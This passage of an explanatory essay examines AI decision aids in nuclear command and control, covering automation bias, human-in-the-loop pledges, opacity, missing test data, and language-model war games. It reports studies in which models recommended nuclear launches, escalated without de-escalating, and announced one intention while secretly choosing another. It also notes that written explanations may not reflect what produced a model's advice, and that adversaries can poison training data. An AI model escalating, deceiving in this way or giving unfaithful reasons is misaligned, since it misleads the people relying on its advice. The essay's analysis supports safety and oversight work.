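He mainly proposes giving leaders more time, either by moving away from launch on warning or by taking silo-based missiles off high alert. He also wants operators to learn the limits of AI and treat it with some skepticism. More time alone would not eliminate automation bias, because officers also need independent evidence to check the aid against and must be willing to use that evidence. Participants in the thesis experiment could see all 25 indicators, and nearly a third of those with a reliable aid still launched.

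Depp and Scharre agree that having a human present is not enough, but they are more hopeful about design. They would give machines the work that needs speed and precision, and leave context and judgment to people. Small design choices could matter. They note that when software detects a missile being fueled, an analyst may look for more information if it reports "fueling" but assume the worst if it reports "preparing to launch".

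American practice already requires two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radars, to confirm a missile attack. Depp and Scharre ask whether the Pentagon should also require two independent AI systems with different algorithms and training data. If each system raised a false alarm on one day in a thousand and their errors were unrelated, both would raise one on the same day only once in a million days. But if the same sunlit cloud triggered false alarms in both, the second system would add almost no protection. An officer would also find it harder to overrule two systems that agreed on a mistake than one.

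Writers at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, another Washington advocacy group, are also more favorable to decision aids than Klare is. *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) argues that good aids would give leaders more time and reduce the risk of Cold War-style close calls. Higgins takes automation bias seriously, and says that leaders should always be able to check the aid against other sources and that the warning system should still work without AI.

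*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives examples of what an aid might do. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to screen out false missile tracks. Other software could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or recognize that a sensor was faulty. These tools address the kind of error that Petrov faced, and they are the strongest argument against rejecting decision aids altogether. Agahi also warns that detecting a launch is easier than judging what it means, because AI may lack the political and military context.

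A more skeptical reply, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), argues that political leaders are too confident in themselves to hand over the most important decision of their lives, or to follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. The essay recommends focusing on arms races, misperception and weapons that shorten decision time.

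This argument is persuasive about presidents who knowingly defer to a computer, but less so about a president who trusts a general who has trusted a computer. The author also observes that leaders under time pressure tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear. If a decision aid supplies the first assessment, a self-confident leader may lock in on it and regard it as his own judgment.

### What governments have promised

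In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States formally committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. Chris McGuire, who worked on the issue at the White House, told ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials found the idea odd when he suggested it in 2021. He thinks it got into the review almost because they had bigger concerns. Britain and France made similar commitments later in 2022.

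The word "informing" extends the promise to the work done before a president decides. Later statements have often been narrower. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", a sentence that does not mention the information behind the decision. Vaddi considers it a diplomatic success that both governments published the same sentence, but he would not call it an agreement.

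In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which Kimball quotes in the notes to his speech. The nonbinding resolution urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that keep AI-equipped command systems under human control and prevent them from starting nuclear decisions on their own.

Russia and the United States restated their positions in reports to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. Russia wrote that human involvement and judgment play a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces and called this an "immutable constant". The United States repeated its promise to keep a human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions. The conference ended without a consensus document.

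The United States has made less progress in getting other governments to adopt its broader wording. According to Kimball, the State Department included the wording in a 2023 draft of a political declaration on military AI, but the published version leaves it out. Kimball also says that diplomacy on the declaration's principles has stalled under the second Trump administration.

### Why the advocates call it necessary but insufficient

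All these promises would rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, which is why the advocates support them. But Kimball complains that the major powers have not held sustained talks about how to put the principle into practice. Depp and Scharre point out that the American wording does not say whether a person may simply deliver an algorithm's recommendation to the president or must understand the data and form a separate judgment. An officer who only reads the aid's conclusion aloud would meet the first standard but not the second.

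The promises also don't cover dangers that arise before anyone considers using nuclear weapons. In the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), Klare and Xiaodon Liang imagine software that helps officers plan conventional strikes. If its programmers or training data give too little weight to escalation, it might recommend attacking a site that also serves the enemy's nuclear forces. The enemy might then believe that a nuclear attack had begun, even though a person had approved every strike and the attacking state had kept its nuclear promise.

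Klare and Liang, like Kimball, would separate early warning from launch authority, so that a person has to carry information from one to the other. They also want the Pentagon, as it modernizes its aging command system, to keep the system's several layers of human review and leave out unnecessary new software. Separation would stop a false alarm from passing automatically into a launch system, but it would do little about automation bias, because the person in between could still accept the alarm without question.

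A promise to keep a human in the loop would be more useful if it specified what that person must be able to do. Officers could have the right to see the sensor data separately from the aid's conclusion, and commanders could regularly plant errors in exercises and count how many the crews catch. Governments could publish the results without revealing how their software works, although a government whose crews missed many errors would have good reason to keep the results secret.

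## Advice that cannot be explained or tested against real cases

Arms-control advocates doubt that crews will be able to recognize a decision aid's mistakes. They argue that nobody can see why the software gave a particular answer, that nobody has data on nuclear attacks between armed rivals to test it with, that it misreads intentions and political context, and that adversaries can deceive or hack it. Klare presents these claims together, but they rest on different evidence and call for different remedies.

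Opacity and missing data are most serious together. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. Engineers trust a new bridge design because they can check the calculations. An AI aid that judges whether a nuclear attack is coming may have neither a track record nor reasoning that anyone can check.

### Why users cannot see the reasons

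A programmer who writes every instruction can, in principle, trace a program's path from input to output. In machine learning, a vast set of internal numbers is adjusted until the outputs fit the training data. Lin (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that people who inspect those numbers generally cannot turn them into understandable rules. Lin is a Stanford researcher who sits on the Science and Security Board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

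Klare's premise that AI systems are opaque still holds in 2026, although language models now write out reasons for their advice. An officer can check the facts in those reasons, but the reasons may not show what produced the answer.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised an imaginary country on whether to launch nuclear weapons at an opponent that could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of 30 runs. Telling it to write all its analysis in English raised the figure to 93 percent. With the same English prompt but an instruction to reason in Japanese, the figure was 37 percent. An official who read an English explanation that called launching the "dominant strategy" would not have learned that the choice of language could reverse the advice.

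The launch rates themselves are weak evidence about a real crisis. The prompt included the leaders' expectation that they would win, left out civilian deaths and made victory certain if they launched. Five of the nine models recommended launching in most runs, regardless of the language.

### What the missing data would show

The only nuclear attacks in history were on Japan, which had no nuclear weapons. Klare concludes that nobody can fully trust a decision aid for nuclear war, because war games cannot accurately predict how leaders would behave in one. Better models do not solve this problem, because there has never been a nuclear war between nuclear-armed states to test them against.

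Engineers can test software against real cases more easily for some tasks than for others. Countries regularly test missiles and launch space rockets, so engineers can check whether software recognizes a launch. They have no comparable record for judging whether troop movements and a failed satellite mean that a rival is about to strike. The analysts Klare quotes on the "zero actual data" problem were writing about warnings of a preemptive attack, for which real cases are scarcest.

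This example extends the earlier calculation about rare attacks, again with invented numbers. Suppose an aid detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 peaceful cases. The table shows how often an alarm would be right when the aid is used alone and when a second sensor with the same error rates must agree.

| Share of cases that are attacks | Source of the alarm | Chance the alarm is right |
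|---|---|---|
| One in a million | One aid | About 1% |
| One in a thousand | One aid | About 91% |
| One in a million | Two sensors with independent errors | About 99% |
| One in a million | Two sensors that share 1% of their false alarms | About 49% |
| One in a million | Two sensors that share all their false alarms | About 1% |

A second sensor is therefore very valuable, but even a small overlap in errors removes much of the benefit.

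Engineers can estimate the false-alarm rate from peacetime data, but they would need about 30,000 peaceful cases without a false alarm to be 95 percent confident that the rate was no higher than one in 10,000. If each case is a day, collecting them would take 82 years. The rate might also be higher in a crisis than in peacetime, because forces disperse and cyberattacks disrupt sensors.

Nobody can measure the aid's detection rate on real attacks. This matters greatly to a government that fears missing an attack, but less to one that fears launching by mistake. If the aid detected only 50 percent of attacks, an alarm in the one-in-a-thousand case would still be right about 83 percent of the time. A hidden cause of error common to both sensors would make alarms far less reliable than a low detection rate would.

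Lin describes an error of this kind from November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, causing a false alarm. A realistic tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would generate, so Lin thinks an AI that combined the warning data would almost certainly have judged the attack real. An aid that took its data directly from the radars and satellites might have found that they had detected nothing.

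### Shanahan's warning about false confidence

In a 2025 article for the Arms Control Association, Jack Shanahan argued that an error in one AI model could spread through the many systems connected to nuclear command and give leaders false confidence in the combined information. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and conventional sensors and intelligence networks feed information into the wider NC3 network.

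Suppose image software mistakes a truck for a missile launcher. A language model repeats the finding in an intelligence summary, and a third program counts the image and the summary as two signs of an attack. The president then hears that two sources agree, although both rest on the same mistake, and may not know that AI produced them. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

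He described a plausible mechanism but cited no case in which it had misled a nuclear command. He also wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Strategic Command later said that AI helps it interpret large streams of data, which makes his concern about indirect influence more pressing.

Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, said the most consequential risks may come from AI that shapes what commanders believe and increasingly acts on their behalf, even if it never has authority over nuclear weapons.

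### Intent, context and doubt

Klare wrote in 2023 that AI systems cannot assess intent or context. He argued that software might classify troop movements as hostile when a human analyst would consider the political situation and recognize a routine rotation. He added that machines cannot have the doubts that led Stanislav Petrov to dismiss a false alarm.

This premise is outdated, because language models can now take political context into account and express doubt. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues found in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) that when models advised China in a sample of scenarios, a quarter of their answers mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. In a simulated crisis that Payne reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2 wrote that time pressure might bias its assessments toward the worst case, though it later chose a large nuclear campaign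 in the same scenario.

The questions now are how well models judge context and whether their uncertainty affects their advice. Payne found that models generally forecast an opponent's moves accurately in games without a deadline, but were sometimes disastrously wrong as a deadline approached.

In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 was close to winning and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated sharply and won.

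Kimball writes that AI systems are well known for sounding confident when they are wrong. This is especially dangerous in judgments of intent, which Lin considers less suited to AI because users cannot easily check them against known facts.

### War games played by language models

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming program at Stanford University, gave the best-known warning about AI advice in a crisis. "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation," she told *Politico*, as The Decoder reported.

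The findings come from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which Schneider co-wrote. In each game, one language model controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days and chose among 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 games.

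GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In the scenario with no initial conflict, nuclear attacks were only 0.21 percent of GPT-3.5's actions, but that still averaged 1.2 per game. GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, averaged about 20. No model significantly de-escalated during a game. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned from a literature that focuses more on escalation than on de-escalation, but they did not test this explanation.

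Payne's study used newer models and a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear-armed leaders in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% |
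| GPT-5.2 | 64% |

All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times only because the game randomly made some moves more extreme than the player intended. No model chose any of the eight concession options. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline but used them in every game that had one, so testing it only without a deadline would have made it look much safer than it was.

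Other recent results are less alarming. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. In the first game, the countries staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, came closer to testing a decision aid. They asked eight models to recommend actions to real countries and collected about 380,000 answers on four areas of nuclear policy. In the crisis scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. The models recommended threatening nuclear use much more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

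Their most troubling finding for a user is that the models' answers were inconsistent. They put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. They used a setting that allows random variation, so a military could change it to make the answers more repeatable, though not necessarily better.

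These studies show that a model's advice can depend on details that should not matter, and that restraint in one test does not guarantee restraint in another. They do not show that leaders with decision aids would use nuclear weapons more often. In the games by Rivera and Payne, models acted as governments instead of advising people who could reject their advice. Jensen and colleagues tested advice, but they limited the models to fixed answers that did not include requesting more information, and they had no human answers for comparison.

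Few studies compare language models with humans. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), another study involving Schneider, compared them with human experts in a game about a conflict between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or state the team's actions directly.

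A response to Payne on War on the Rocks points out that war games run with language models provide data about the models, not about human behavior in conflict. They are therefore a poor guide to how a real crisis would unfold, but a reasonable way to find faults in a possible adviser. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, recommends this use and argues that no such game should inform crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument that the system is safe for that purpose.

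None of these results apply directly to software that only classifies missile tracks. They concern aids that write assessments or propose responses.

### Deception and hacking

An adversary can deceive software that is working as designed by feeding it false information, or hack it by altering the software or its data. Klare warns of both and says no amount of spending on cybersecurity will make nuclear command systems safe from sophisticated adversaries. Shanahan adds that an adversary could forge video of a leader's statements or tailor disinformation to distort the signs that warning analysts watch for.

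This premise still holds, but a rival has little reason to fake its own nuclear attack, because the victim might retaliate. It has more reason to hide a real attack or to disrupt sensors during a conventional war. A third party might want to provoke a war between two enemies.

People and ordinary computers can also be deceived. With AI, an adversary could corrupt the training data too, and the tampering would be harder to find because the system is opaque.

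### Lin's test and the case against human advisers

Lin rejects a single verdict on AI in nuclear systems and proposes judging each use separately. A use is less risky if:

- mistakes would have minor consequences
- companies already use AI for something similar
- people have time to review the output
- users can check the output against known facts
- the rest of the system works without the AI
- safeguards could limit the worst results of a failure

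The more of these conditions a use meets, the stronger the case for it, though Lin does not combine them into a score. The case is strong for software that predicts when missile parts need replacing. It is weak for software that recommends a response during an attack, because the stakes are enormous, time is short and nobody can check the advice against a known right answer. A tool that screens out false missile tracks falls in between, because its errors could be serious but engineers can test it on real launches and officers can keep the older system running alongside it.

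This approach is more useful than arguing for or against decision aids in general, but it depends on governments being honest about which conditions they meet.

A defender of decision aids can reply that human advisers have the same faults. No general has fought a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed rival, and people often cannot explain their own judgments accurately. Researchers can also put the same question to a model thousands of times, which they cannot do with a general.

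The reply defeats the argument that leaders should reject any adviser that is opaque and untested, but it does not show that an aid is as good as a human adviser. A president can ask a general what would change his mind, and the general can draw on knowledge that was never recorded in a database. Lin adds that people without a genuine fear of nuclear war are probably not the best people to make decisions about it. Different advisers may also make different mistakes, while copies of one model at several command posts could all make the same one.

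### Limits, reviews and reporting

Lin's conditions support Kimball's proposed ban on AI targeting more strongly in wartime than in peacetime, when planners have time to review the results. A ban covering both would be simpler to state and would prevent unnoticed errors from entering war plans years before a crisis, but it would rule out software that might help planners reduce civilian deaths.

Kimball also wants warning software physically separated from launch authority. An intruder who corrupted the warning data would then not gain a route to the weapons. This separation works better against hacking than against opacity or missing data.

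Fail-safe reviews address a wider range of failures. In such a review, a government searches its own nuclear systems for ways an error, accident or intrusion could lead to nuclear use. Shanahan proposes a similar process in which officials would trace AI's influence through conventional and nuclear systems, use teams of simulated attackers to probe for weaknesses, and prohibit uses whose combined risks are too great. Such a review could find two supposedly independent warnings that depend on the same model, but it could not supply the missing data on real attacks.

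The obvious objection to Kimball's proposal for regular reports to an international expert group is that they may expose weaknesses. An adversary who learned from them which sensors an aid relies on, or which errors it makes, could work out how to fool it.

Governments could avoid much of this danger by reporting which tasks they bar AI from doing, what tests an aid must pass and whether officers can work without it, while keeping sensor details and failure records secret. Rivals would still have trouble verifying the reports because, as Lin notes, inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing its code, and a determined state could disguise the code's purpose. The reports might do little to reassure an adversary, but to write them, each government would have to find out where its own nuclear forces depend on AI.
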